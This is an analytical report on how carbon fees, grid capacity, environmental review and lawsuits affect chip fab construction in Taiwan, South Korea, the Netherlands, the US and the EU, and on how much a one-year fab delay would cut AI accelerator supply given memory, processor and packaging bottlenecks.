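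TSMC's voluntary target is much more demanding: it aims to get 60% of its electricity worldwide from renewable sources by 2030, compared with 20.1% in 2025. The renewable projects it has contracts with should supply about 15.8 billion kWh a year once they are all running. That would have covered 61% of its electricity use in Taiwan in 2025, but it would cover only about a third in 2030 if that use grows as fast as the company's total did from 2021 to 2025.

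The Taiwan Climate Action Network considers TSMC's commitments insufficient and wants fab expansions to include solar panels and storage. A proposed law would require large electricity users to provide more generation and storage. TSMC can afford the equipment, but Taiwan has little spare land and offshore wind farms take years to build. This requirement would delay fabs only if companies had to secure the renewable power before opening a plant and couldn't pay a fee instead.

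### What a carbon fee costs per wafer

Taiwan's carbon fee applies to emissions from 2025, and companies made their first payments in 2026. The standard rate is NT$300 (about US$9) per tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. Companies with approved reduction plans can pay NT$100 or NT$50. Manufacturers pay the fee on emissions from generating the electricity they buy as well as on emissions from their own plants.

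TSMC's plants and the electricity they bought caused 13.3 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, or 0.89 tonnes per wafer. A leading-edge wafer causes more than the average. The highest figure in TSMC's product data is 5.8 tonnes, but this includes emissions from making the raw materials, and the fab pays no fee on those emissions. The fee on a leading-edge wafer should therefore lie between the two rows of the table. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, so the percentages assume US$20,000 for a wafer, a common estimate for its 3-nanometre process.

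| Emissions per wafer | Cost at Taiwan's standard rate | Cost at US$100 per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 tonnes (TSMC average) | US$8, or 0.04% of the price | US$89, or 0.4% |
| 5.8 tonnes (highest footprint, with raw materials) | US$53, or 0.3% | US$580, or 2.9% |

No chipmaker would cancel a leading-edge fab over a cost of 0.3%, and even a carbon price of US$100 per tonne would probably not change its plans. At the standard rate, TSMC's Taiwanese plants would owe about NT$3.9 billion a year, compared with the company's net income of NT$1.7 trillion in 2025.

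The price of electricity affects TSMC's costs more than the carbon fee does. TSMC values 900 GWh of energy savings at NT$3.85 billion, which implies a price of about NT$4.3 per kWh. The carbon fee adds NT$0.14 per kWh, or 3%. Taipower has also sold electricity at a loss. The Taipei Times reports an estimate that supplying TSMC added NT$18.4 billion to Taipower's deficit in 2023, nearly five times what TSMC would owe in carbon fees. Taiwan's energy policy has therefore probably lowered TSMC's costs overall.

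### Power lines for Yongin

South Korea's problem is getting electricity to its fabs. *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료* (황, 2026) puts the expected demand of the Yongin cluster at 15 GW, of which 9 GW is for Samsung's fabs and 6 GW for SK hynix's. If the fabs drew 15 GW all year, they would consume about 131 billion kWh, nearly half of Taiwan's annual consumption.

Large power stations on the country's east coast already run below capacity because there are too few lines to carry their output to the Seoul region. The state utility, KEPCO, is building high-voltage direct-current lines to carry 8 GW across the country. A converter station in Hanam, just outside Seoul, is to turn half of that into alternating current for Hanam and south-eastern Gyeonggi province.

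KEPCO began planning the Hanam project in 2016 and meant to finish it in 2019. Residents objected to the station near their homes, and in 2024 the city refused building permits. A provincial appeals commission overturned the refusal, but the dispute continued. The energy ministry and KEPCO offered to put the equipment indoors, bury all 35 kilometres of the line and let residents monitor safety.

Residents rejected the deal in December 2026, with 57.3% of counted votes against it, according to 헤럴드경제's *‘동해안-수도권 송전선로 관문’ 동서울변환소 증설, 주민투표 부결* (2026). The ministry intends to go ahead anyway. Under a law on the national grid, the ministry's approval of a project also counts as approval by the local authorities, so Hanam can no longer block the station by withholding permits.

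Local permission was a bigger obstacle here than generating capacity. The power stations exist, and KEPCO could have built the converter station years ago if the city and its residents had agreed. But the delay has not clearly held back a fab. SK hynix still plans to open its first Yongin fab in 2027, and the earlier delays there had other causes, including the dispute over water. According to *호남 반도체 산단 6GW 전력공급 협약 연내 추진…용인 9GW는 내년* (이, 2026), KEPCO has agreed to supply Samsung with about 6 GW from 2029 and aims to sign an agreement for the last 3 GW in 2027.

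A supply agreement doesn't guarantee electricity on the agreed date. 황 notes that when lines and substations are completed also depends on permits and on the fabs' own schedules. If construction of the Hanam station began in early 2027 and took three years, it would open in 2030, a year after Samsung's supply is due to begin. Gas-fired plants planned for Samsung's site could cover part of the gap.

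Residents and climate campaigners also sued to cancel the government's approval of Samsung's site but have not stopped the project. Ko (2026) reported in *Yongin national chip cluster construction begins this month amid compensation, fast-track risks* that work was due to start in October. People living along the planned power lines warn of a "second Miryang", according to Pressian's *"없는 놈 삶터만 짓밟나"* (2026), referring to the southern city where villagers fought a transmission line for years before KEPCO completed it in 2014. The new grid law removes the local veto, but protests and land disputes could still slow construction.

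Funding may also cause delays. KEPCO plans to spend 113 trillion won on the grid by 2038. It asked Samsung and SK hynix to prepay 25 trillion won (US$18.4 billion) in electricity bills, presumably to help fund that work, but both companies refused (Jie, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix reject Kepco’s W25tr power-bill proposal*).

The government also wants to build four memory fabs in Honam, in the south-west, which would need about 6.3 GW. KEPCO expects to supply the first 3 GW from 2029. To save time, it may run lines along state roads and rivers. Segye Ilbo's *“호남 반도체산단 전격전”* (2026) reports that the government is also seeking to waive the usual feasibility study for the first lines. Building in Honam avoids some of the trouble of bringing power to the Seoul region, but *Reliance on nuclear power clouds southwestern chip cluster plan* (Nam, 2026) reports that demand is growing faster than renewable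 capacity and that the government is turning to nuclear power.

### ASML and the Dutch grid

ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September 2026. *ASML begins building new 20,000-workplace Eindhoven campus* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the first buildings should open in 2029 with at least 3,000 staff. *ASML start bouw campus in Eindhoven voor 20.000 werknemers* (IO+, 2026) links the expansion to growing demand for AI chips. A long delay could limit how many EUV machines chipmakers can buy in the 2030s.

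The grid around Eindhoven is full, and many new customers have to wait for a connection until network operators build more lines and substations. The shortage is physical, so abolishing the queue would change who waits but wouldn't add capacity. However, slow permits for new lines and substations prolong the shortage.

ASML has not had to wait for power. Nieuws.nl's *Burgemeester Eindhoven* (2026) reports that ASML's campus has a secure supply thanks to TenneT, the national grid operator, and that the mayor promised to do everything possible for the company. But the full grid has stalled housing projects in the region, according to Omroep Brabant's *Grootste partij trekt aan de bel over groei ASML* (2026). This could affect ASML because its new employees will need housing.

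Dutch nitrogen rules are a separate obstacle. Farms, traffic and construction machinery release nitrogen compounds that settle on heaths and bogs, where they help common plants crowd out rare ones. European law protects many of these places, so a builder may need a permit or have to show that a project won't harm them. In 2019 the country's highest administrative court struck down the system for granting such permits, which stalled thousands of projects. The court ended an exemption for construction work in 2022, and in 2024 it made it harder for companies to offset new emissions with cuts on the same site.

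The nitrogen rules could have blocked ASML's campus even if enough electricity was available, but construction has started, and there is no good evidence that the rules delayed it. ASML's importance has helped it with other obstacles. In 2024, after the company warned that it might expand abroad, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport, training and the power grid around Eindhoven.

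## Environmental review and the time it takes to build a fab

A chipmaker that wants to build a fab in the United States needs permits for its air emissions and wastewater, and often for filling wetlands. If it takes federal money, it may also have to wait for a federal environmental review. Environmental review probably delayed the start of Micron's New York memory fab by about a year, but slower construction accounts for most of the two-year postponement in the company's 2025 schedule. American fabs take longer to build than those in East Asia. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from permits, because the best-known study covers only the time after construction begins.

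### Permits a builder needs first

Under the Clean Air Act, a large new plant needs one permit before its owner starts to build anything that will emit pollutants, and another to operate. State or local agencies issue most of these permits, and the EPA can comment on the drafts. *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2017 report in which presidential science advisers found that permitting could take 12 to 18 months for larger fabs. In September 2025, the EPA announced that companies could build the parts of a plant that emit nothing while they wait for the air permit.

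Air permits can also slow down a fab that is already running, because changing its tools or chemicals may require a new permit. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how Intel avoided this in Oregon. A flexible permit let the company make 150 to 200 changes at one fab without separate approvals, as long as total emissions stayed under an agreed limit. Intel's representatives said that without this permit, continued delays would probably have pushed the company's investment to other states, Ireland or Israel.

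Anyone who wants to fill a federally protected wetland needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, and normally has to restore or create other wetlands in exchange. Builders may also have to consult federal agencies about endangered species and historic sites.

States and towns add their own requirements. New York's State Environmental Quality Review Act requires state and local agencies to study a project's effects before they approve it. Arizona has no general law of this kind. VerWey reports that when GlobalFoundries planned a fab in Malta, New York, it also had to wait for two town boards to change their zoning.

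A company can apply for most permits at the same time, so adding up the months for each one overstates the delay. Construction can begin once the slowest approval is granted.

### How the CHIPS Act brought in federal review

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to "major federal actions", which include many decisions to fund or permit a project. A company that built a fab with its own money, on land without protected wetlands, could often avoid NEPA review. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 changed this. It offered chipmakers about $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, and a federal grant to a fab could count as a major federal action. CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction* notes that air and hazardous-waste rules had previously been the main permitting programmes that slowed fabs.

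NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act* lists three levels of review. A project of a kind that rarely does significant harm can get a categorical exclusion. An environmental assessment is a concise study for cases where the effects are uncertain or probably small. An environmental impact statement is a detailed study that also compares alternatives. Micron's new fab in Boise, Idaho, started with an assessment, and the public had 30 days to comment on the CHIPS Program Office's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* (2024). Micron's New York project needed an impact statement.

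Before the CHIPS Act passed, VerWey warned that environmental reviews could badly delay fabs, citing government data showing that 1,276 impact statements filed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years. That average is a poor forecast for fabs because it includes projects such as highways and pipelines, which cross many properties and jurisdictions. In 2023, Congress also set a general two-year limit for impact statements, though agencies can extend it.

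The Building Chips in America Act of October 2024 went further. It exempts CHIPS funding decisions from NEPA if a project meets any one of three conditions:

- construction began by the end of 2024;
- the federal support consists only of loans or loan guarantees;
- grants cover no more than 10% of the project's cost.

The exemption does not change state review or the air, water and wetland permits a fab needs. A wetland permit from the Army Corps is itself a federal decision, so it can trigger NEPA review even when the grant is exempt. Micron's New York project had not started construction by the end of 2024, and it had many wetlands to fill.

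A 2025 Supreme Court ruling on a proposed Utah railway has probably done more to protect future projects from lawsuits. The court told judges to defer to federal agencies on how much an environmental review needs to cover. Fortune (2025) reported that the three liberal justices agreed with the outcome but on narrower grounds. The ruling doesn't bind state courts when they apply state environmental laws, and Micron's opponents sued in state court.

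### Micron's New York project

In October 2022, Micron announced that it would spend up to $100 billion over more than 20 years on as many as four fabs in Clay, near Syracuse. It planned to start construction in 2024. Micron is the only American company that makes DRAM, the type of memory chip that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory.

The federal CHIPS office and a county development agency jointly reviewed Micron's project in Clay, New York, with the Army Corps and the EPA also involved. In June, they published the *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025). The county agency approved the final version on 7 November (WRVO, 2025). In mid-December, the state issued permits covering wetlands, water quality and protected species, according to *DEC clears path for Micron project in Central New York* (2025). The CHIPS office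 approved funding on 16 December.

Construction began in January 2026. The state issued the air permit for the first two fabs on 31 March, and Micron poured the first concrete in July. The state received the air application on 5 November 2025, according to a permit listing from EPA (2025) that appears to be for this project. If that was the original application, not a revision, the permit took less than five months, compared with the 12 to 18 months in the 2017 report.

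Wetlands were a large part of the review. Jobs to Move America (2025), a group that campaigns for good jobs and environmental protection in publicly funded projects, objected that the project would permanently destroy 193 acres (78 hectares) of wetlands. Micron offered to create about twice that area in neighbouring Oswego County, NCC News reports. New wetlands there can't hold back floodwater or filter runoff in Clay. Richard Smardon, a founder of the New York State Wetland Forum, worried about the cumulative effect, since a large factory attracts other development.

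New York's Department of Environmental Conservation concluded that the fabs and the expanded wastewater plant would conflict with the state's climate targets, but it approved both projects on grounds of national security and domestic chip supply.

### How much of the delay came from review

The final impact statement contained a new construction schedule. Construction Dive compared it with the earlier one:

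| Fab | Earlier schedule | Schedule of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late 2025 to second quarter of 2028 | Second quarter of 2026 to third quarter of 2030 |
| 2 | 2028 to 2030 | Late 2030 to late 2033 |
| 3 | Start around 2033 | Start in third quarter of 2035 |
| 4 | Start one quarter earlier than in the new schedule | Completion of the whole site in 2041 |

The start of construction on the first fab slipped by two quarters and the finish by nine. Even if environmental review caused all of the delay in starting, it would explain only two of those nine quarters. The other seven come from construction itself, which went from about two and a half years to more than four.

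Micron said it had updated its milestones to reflect other companies' experience building new fabs in the United States. The county executive, Ryan McMahon, blamed longer construction cycles and labour shortages. Neither mentioned environmental review. Part of the change may also come from how the milestones are defined. After Micron supplied more information, Tom's Hardware (2025) wrote that the first fab would be complete in 2028 and come online around 2030, with no delay compared with the company's mid-2025 plans.

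The earlier delay, from a planned start in 2024 to the actual start in January 2026, is harder to explain. Micron couldn't legally fill the wetlands until it had the permits. But memory prices collapsed in 2023 and the company cut its investment sharply, so it might not have started on time even if it had had every permit. Its CHIPS award also wasn't final until December 2024.

By 2025, prices had recovered and the money was available. Micron began work within weeks of getting the main approvals, which suggests that it had been waiting for them. If review was the main obstacle only after the award became final, it delayed the start by about 13 months. That estimate is rough, since Micron might have used some of that time for design and hiring anyway.

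Money and demand have led Micron to shift investment towards Idaho. It moved about $1.2 billion of federal support from New York to its second new fab in Boise and sped up construction there. Construction Briefing reports that the government also amended the funding agreement so that the permitted start of Micron's first two New York fabs changed by two years. Micron expects the second Idaho fab to produce chips before the first New York one, so Idaho should make up part of the output that New York won't provide before 2030. Building next to an existing site also lets Micron share staff and equipment, so the move isn't good evidence that New York's rules drove the investment away.

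### The lawsuits against the project

Two groups, Neighbors for a Better Micron and Jobs to Move America, have sued twice in a state trial court in Albany. In January, their *Verified Petition* (2026) asked the court to cancel the final impact statement and every approval based on it. They argue that the agencies rushed the review and gave the public only a few days more than the legal minimum to comment.

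Their best argument is probably about climate. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Neighbors for a Better Micron v. Onondaga County Industrial Development Agency*, the groups contend that the draft lacked the analysis of greenhouse gas emissions required by the agreed scope of the review. If they are right, the public had no chance to comment on that analysis before the agency approved the final version. They also object that the state accepted funding for unidentified projects as an emissions offset. The agencies reply that they used all the information available at the time and that cancelling the permits would waste time and money.

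The US Department of Justice supported Micron in a filing in late July. Central Current's *In Micron lawsuit, DOJ's filing raises a question* reports the department's argument that the case threatens national security and could become a "litigation template" against other federally funded fabs. The department also wanted the state court to defer to agencies as the Supreme Court requires under NEPA, because it said New York's review law does much the same thing. That comparison goes too far because New York's law also requires agencies to attach practicable protective measures to their approvals, as NYSDEC (2026), the state environmental department, did in its findings on the wastewater plant.

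At a hearing in late August, Judge Thomas Marcelle asked how a state trial judge could weigh national security against the word of the federal government. But most of the questions were about what the review left out and whether including it would have made any difference. The judge doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

The second petition, filed on 31 July 2026, challenges two permits rather than the whole review. TechSpot's *Lawsuit claims Micron's $100 billion New York chip fab could discharge* (2026) identifies them as the air permit and the permit for the Oak Orchard wastewater plant, which the state issued on 10 April. The county is expanding the plant for more than $1 billion to treat Micron's wastewater. The plant's permitted average discharge into the Oneida River will rise from about 38,000 to 117,000 cubic metres a day.

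The wastewater permit requires quarterly tests for 40 PFAS, but has no binding limit on them. If the plant's combined discharge contains more than 10 nanograms per litre of PFOA or PFOS, the operator has to investigate and reduce the release. At full flow, that threshold is a little over one gram a day of each chemical. The groups have a reasonable complaint here, because a fab could stay below both thresholds while releasing large amounts of the shorter-chain PFAS that chipmakers now mostly use.

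Micron declined to discuss the case but pointed to the project's "extensive environmental review and permitting". Bloomberg's *Don’t Let Lawsuits Derail Micron’s $100 Billion Plant* (2026), an editorial about the first lawsuit, opposed using the courts against the project. The Justice Department accused the groups of using environmental law as a pretext. Jobs to Move America has aims besides clean water, but those aims don't affect whether the permits comply with state law.

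The July case also appears to be pending. If the groups won it, the state might be able to add PFAS limits while construction continued, since the fab won't discharge process wastewater for several years. Losing the air permit would be more serious, because Micron needs it to build the parts of the fab that will emit pollutants. A victory in the January case could stop the most work, because it would also cancel the wetlands approvals. In May, Micron (2026) still planned to produce its first wafer in 2030, so even a long stoppage now would not affect memory supply before then.

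### Construction times by country

VerWey's report is the usual source for the claim that America builds fabs slowly. It uses the World Fab Forecast, an industry database, to compare 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. For each one, VerWey counted the days from the start of construction to the start of production, then averaged them by region:

| Region | Average days |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
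| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| The Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The gap between American and Taiwanese fab construction times widened from the 1990s to the 2010s. The American average rose from 665 days to 918, while Taiwan's rose only from 610 to 642. Over the same period, the number of new American fabs fell from 55 a decade to 22.

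These figures can't support VerWey's claim that permitting causes part of the American delay, because they count time only from the start of construction, after a company has obtained most of the approvals it needs to build. A country where permits take five years could still rank first in the table. VerWey acknowledges that the averages leave out the time before construction, but still uses them to argue for faster permits.

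Southeast Asia has the longest average construction time in the table, which also weakens the argument. VerWey praises Singapore for offering chipmakers prepared sites with power, roads and even finished buildings, but if such help were the main reason for fast construction, the region's average should not be the longest.

The averages also combine fabs of very different sizes. Taiwan's fabs that can start at least 100,000 wafers a month took 731 days on average, almost as long as the average American fab of any size. The United States built no fabs that large on new sites in those 30 years. The data exclude expansions of existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often prefer to building on new sites.

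The American average for the last decade covers only 22 fabs, so one unusual project could distort it. Intel began building Fab 42 in Arizona in 2011, left the building empty for years because demand for its processors was weak, and started production there in 2020. If the sample counts Fab 42 as a nine-year project, removing it would lower the average from 918 days to about 805. Weak demand at one company would then explain almost half of the increase since the 1990s.

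Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs, reports a much larger gap. It estimates that a fab takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. These totals include permits and design, so they are closer to the time a chipmaker waits. Exyte blames both slow permits and American crews not building around the clock, so faster permits would close only part of the gap.

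### Arizona, Kumamoto, Dresden and New York

Recent plants allow a rough comparison that includes the time before construction:

| Plant | From announcement to start of construction | From start of construction to volume production |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona (first fab) | 11 months | About 43 months |
| TSMC joint venture, Kumamoto (first fab) | 5 months | 32 months |
| TSMC joint venture, Dresden | 12 months | About 40 months (planned) |
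| Micron, New York (first fab) | 39 months | About 55 months (planned) |

Companies choose when to announce a project, so the first column is only a loose guide to how long permits took. Even so, Micron's 39-month wait stands out. Arizona's first fab went from announcement to construction almost as quickly as Dresden's, even though both American sites needed air and water permits. The Arizona site was desert, and TSMC started building there more than a year before the CHIPS Act passed, so a CHIPS review can't have delayed the start. The New York project had extensive wetlands, a state review law and federal money from the outset. Micron's particular site and the reviews it required therefore explain its late start better than American permitting as a whole does.

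TSMC's Arizona project was delayed during construction. In 2023, the company postponed production and blamed a shortage of workers who could install its equipment. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, later complained that permits took at least twice as long as in Taiwan and that the company had spent $35 million drawing up 18,000 construction rules. These are mainly problems with building permits and codes, which a NEPA exemption does not solve.

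TrendForce's *Opening of TSMC Kumamoto Plant Nears, Yet Delay in Arizona Plant* (2024) contrasted Arizona with Kumamoto, where TSMC held its opening ceremony 22 months after construction began. But volume production in Kumamoto started ten months after the ceremony, for a total of about 32 months. That is much longer than VerWey's Japanese average of about 19 months, even though crews had worked day and night. The Kumamoto fab also makes older and simpler chips than the Arizona fab, so part of the remaining difference in time taken is not due to the country.

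### Permitting under the EU Chips Act and its successor

The EU Chips Act of 2023 is meant to speed up permits without removing environmental review. It covers fabs that the European Commission recognises as the first of their kind in the EU. National authorities must handle their applications as quickly as the law allows and give them the highest priority available under national law. Each country must also name an authority to coordinate each project's procedure.

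The act also lets authorities treat a fab as being of "overriding public interest". Under EU nature law, a project that harms a protected site can go ahead on that ground if it has no better alternative and the damage is compensated elsewhere. A fab on a site like Clay would still need to justify the loss of habitat and replace it. The act sets no time limit for a decision, so its effect depends heavily on the local authority.

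Fast permits don't get a fab built if its owner no longer wants it. Intel announced two large fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, in 2022, postponed them in 2024 and cancelled them in 2025, when it was losing money and had too few customers for its factories. Those plants would have added advanced capacity in Europe, which the Dresden fab won't.

On 3 June 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the 2023 Chips Act with the Chips Act 2.0. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) describes the proposal as an attempt to increase demand for European chips, support their design and production, and simplify regulation, and criticises the 2023 act for concentrating too much on large factories and too little on design, packaging, materials and industrial demand. The proposal would keep the 2023 act's three-part structure but repeal the act itself, so its permit rules would survive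 only if the new law repeats them.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) lists five main causes in the Commission's analysis of Europe's weakness in chips: geopolitical tensions, underdeveloped design and manufacturing, a lack of advanced facilities for start-ups, weak demand for advanced European chips, and poor information about supply chains. Slow permitting isn't among them. The Commission's preferred response includes support for "strategic projects" and public purchasing of innovative products. If the Commission is right about the causes, faster permits alone would bring few AI chip fabs to Europe.

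## How much AI compute the rules add or remove

A one-year delay to a leading-edge fab could reduce the world's supply of AI accelerators by one or two million, or not at all. The effect depends on which part of an accelerator is scarcest when the fab should have opened: the processor, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or the packaging. All three are in short supply in late 2026, and analysts disagree about which is scarcest. None of the environmental rules has clearly reduced the number of accelerators so far, although the disputes over memory fabs in South Korea and New York come close to doing so.

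### The bottleneck model

Suppose that a year's supply of processor wafers is enough for L accelerators, the supply of HBM is enough for M, and packaging capacity is enough for P. Output is the smallest of the three:

output = min(L, M, P)

Suppose a rule removes enough processors to build d accelerators. If processors were already the scarcest input, accelerator output falls by d. If there were enough processors for s more accelerators than the other inputs allowed, output falls by d − s, or not at all if s is at least d.

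Relaxing a rule can add compute, but other parts of the supply chain limit the gain. For example, a permit that lets a processor fab open a year early adds accelerators only until memory or packaging runs out.

### Which input is scarcest in late 2026

The scarcest input to AI chips has changed at least once since 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much of each input went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips. Around the end of 2024, they used 98 to 99% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging technology in nearly all high-end accelerators. TSMC then raised that capacity by about 70% in a year, and the four companies' share fell to around 85%. Their share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025.

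Processor supply limited AI chip production less than HBM and CoWoS supply did in those years. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used only 10 to 12% of the most advanced processor wafers in 2025. The fabs were busy, but AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers. They could get little more HBM or CoWoS this way because they had few other buyers to outbid.

In 2025, TSMC was already making Google's newest AI chips on its 3-nanometre process, which it also uses for phone processors. Nvidia and Amazon began moving their main AI chips to this process in 2026. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the chip industry. In March they considered the supply of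 these wafers one of the biggest constraints on AI, if not the biggest, and expected memory to be the next.

TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that HBM had already become the limit in the first half of 2026. It cites a TrendForce forecast that the CoWoS shortfall will narrow from about 20% early in the year to about 10% by the end.

More recent reports show no sign of a surplus at TSMC. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) found all three in short supply. In October, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC doesn't make HBM, so these reports don't show whether memory is even scarcer.

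The memory shortage is unusually hard to end, and Epoch AI expects it to last through 2027. It reports that all three HBM makers have effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and EUV machines. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with the next generation. Making more HBM therefore makes ordinary memory scarcer, which has raised its price so much that switching to HBM is no longer clearly more profitable for manufacturers.

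Memory is probably the scarcest input at the end of 2026, with 3-nanometre wafers close behind and packaging third. This ranking is uncertain, and the differences are probably small because companies plan the inputs together. For example, Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for processors it can't make. A rule that removed several percent of any one input could therefore make it the scarcest.

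TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that the cloud companies his customers supply told him TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck (Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*), though electricity for data centres could in principle limit AI before chips do.

### A processor fab that opens a year late

A fab designed to make 20,000 leading-edge wafers a month would have two-thirds of the current capacity of TSMC's Arizona site. If a permit dispute delayed it by 12 months, it would make 240,000 fewer wafers. If 60% of those wafers were for AI and each AI wafer held 28 good accelerators, the delay would reduce supply by about 4.0 million accelerators.

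The assumption of 28 accelerators per wafer is too high. Only about 60 dies of the largest size a lithography tool can print fit on a wafer, and an accelerator like Nvidia's B200 needs two, so even a wafer without defects would supply only about 30 accelerators. Epoch AI puts the share of good dies on advanced processes at 50 to 85%, which leaves 15 to 25. Packaging failures reduce the number slightly more, because the processors and memory in a failed package are lost too.

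Chiam and colleagues imply even fewer accelerators per wafer, about 6 of Nvidia's new Rubins or 14 of Google's TPU v7s. They calculate that if TSMC moved a quarter of the 437,000 3-nanometre wafers planned for phones in 2026 to AI, it could make about 0.7 million Rubins or about 1.5 million TPUs. The Rubin figure may be so low because each Rubin also needs 3-nanometre networking chips and a share of a CPU.

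| Accelerator | Good accelerators per wafer | Accelerators lost in a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Simple assumption | 28 | 4.0 million |
| Google TPU v7 | About 14 | 2.0 million |
| Nvidia Rubin | About 6 | 0.9 million |

If AI took 86% of the fab's wafers, the share SemiAnalysis expects AI to take of 3-nanometre wafers in 2027, the losses would rise to 2.8 million TPUs or 1.3 million Rubins.

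SemiAnalysis's figures imply that chip designers want about 4.3 billion gigabytes of HBM in 2026. That would be enough for 15 million Rubin GPUs at 288 gigabytes each, so a loss of 0.9 million would be about 6% of the world's output.

The share is much higher when compared with output in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power in H100 equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024, and counts one TPU v7 as about 2.3 of them. The 2.0 million lost TPUs would equal about 4.5 million H100s. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5% of the total for the companies it counted. That total was also about 4.5 million, so the delay would have removed about three months of output at that rate.

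The two percentages differ partly because output has grown since 2025, and partly because a count of accelerators does not reflect a Rubin's greater speed. The 6% figure is the better guide to a future fab, because the industry will be even larger when that fab opens.

These loss figures all depend on processors being the scarcest input. Suppose packaging limits the world to 15 million accelerators, while there are enough processors for 16 million. If the delayed fab reduces the processor supply to enough for 15.1 million, manufacturers still finish 15 million accelerators, so the delay causes no loss.

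A second delay of the same size would reduce the supply of processors to 14.2 million, which would mean 0.8 million fewer accelerators. Neither dispute alone would have reduced accelerator output, so assessing them separately would miss their combined effect.

### A memory fab that opens a year late

A Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory in eight stacks of 12 dies, or 96 dies of 3 gigabytes each. Epoch AI uses a standard size of 11 by 11 millimetres for a stack, and about 520 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Memory makers don't publish their yields, but if 60% of the dies survived manufacturing and stacking, one wafer from a memory fab would supply just over three accelerators.

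A memory fab that made 20,000 wafers a month, all for HBM, would therefore supply enough memory for about 780,000 accelerators a year, or 5% of the 15 million. If half its wafers were for ordinary memory, delaying the fab by a year would reduce supply by about 390,000 accelerators.

A late memory fab reduces AI compute about as much as a late processor fab of the same size, but at different times. If memory is the scarcest input, a delay to the memory fab has its full effect, while a delay to the processor fab may have none. For now, permits at Yongin, where SK hynix and Samsung are building memory fabs, probably matter more to AI compute than permits for processor fabs in Arizona.

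The same figures give an upper limit on the compute lost to the water dispute at Yongin, which held up SK hynix's pipeline for about a year and a half. If the first fab there made 20,000 HBM wafers a month and the dispute alone had delayed it, the loss would be about 1.2 million accelerators. The true loss is probably much smaller, since low memory prices might have delayed the fab anyway and SK hynix's expansion at Cheongju should replace part of the fab's output.

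### What would make up for the loss

**Wafers from other products.** Phone makers would probably bear much of the loss from a late processor fab. TSMC gives AI customers priority because their chips are larger and more expensive, and because AI accounts for most of its growth. Moving a quarter of its phone wafers to AI would replace 109,000 of the 144,000 missing AI wafers. The AI loss would shrink from 0.9 million Rubins to about 0.2 million, or 1.5% of world output.

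TSMC has other ways to make more 3-nanometre wafers. Wei said on the company's October earnings call, according to 华尔街见闻's transcript, that TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production in Taiwan and shifting capacity between processes.

AI companies won't be able to rely for long on wafers diverted from phones. If AI already takes 86% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2027, few will be left to divert, so a delay in opening a fab in 2028 could reduce the supply of accelerators more than a delay in 2026.

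Memory makers have more to reallocate, since most memory still goes into phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free the capacity to make 11 billion gigabits of memory. HBM needs three times the capacity per bit, so the same capacity would make about 3.7 billion gigabits of HBM, enough for 1.6 million Rubins. This is twice what the delayed memory fab would have supplied. But manufacturers have probably already planned for such a fall, and ordinary memory is so profitable that they would want a higher price for HBM before switching.

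Buyers can pay more for chips, but in the short run this mainly changes who gets them. TSMC is reportedly considering a 20% price increase for CoWoS, its advanced packaging (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Epoch AI estimates that packaging makes up about 15% of the cost of an AI chip's components, so this increase would raise the total component cost by about 3%. Few AI companies would buy fewer chips for that reason.

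Higher prices raise output faster for some inputs than for others. New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Reaching 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 would almost triple TSMC's packaging capacity from the end of 2025. Processor and memory makers also need new clean rooms, which take years to build. SemiAnalysis estimated in March that TSMC wouldn't catch up with demand for two years.

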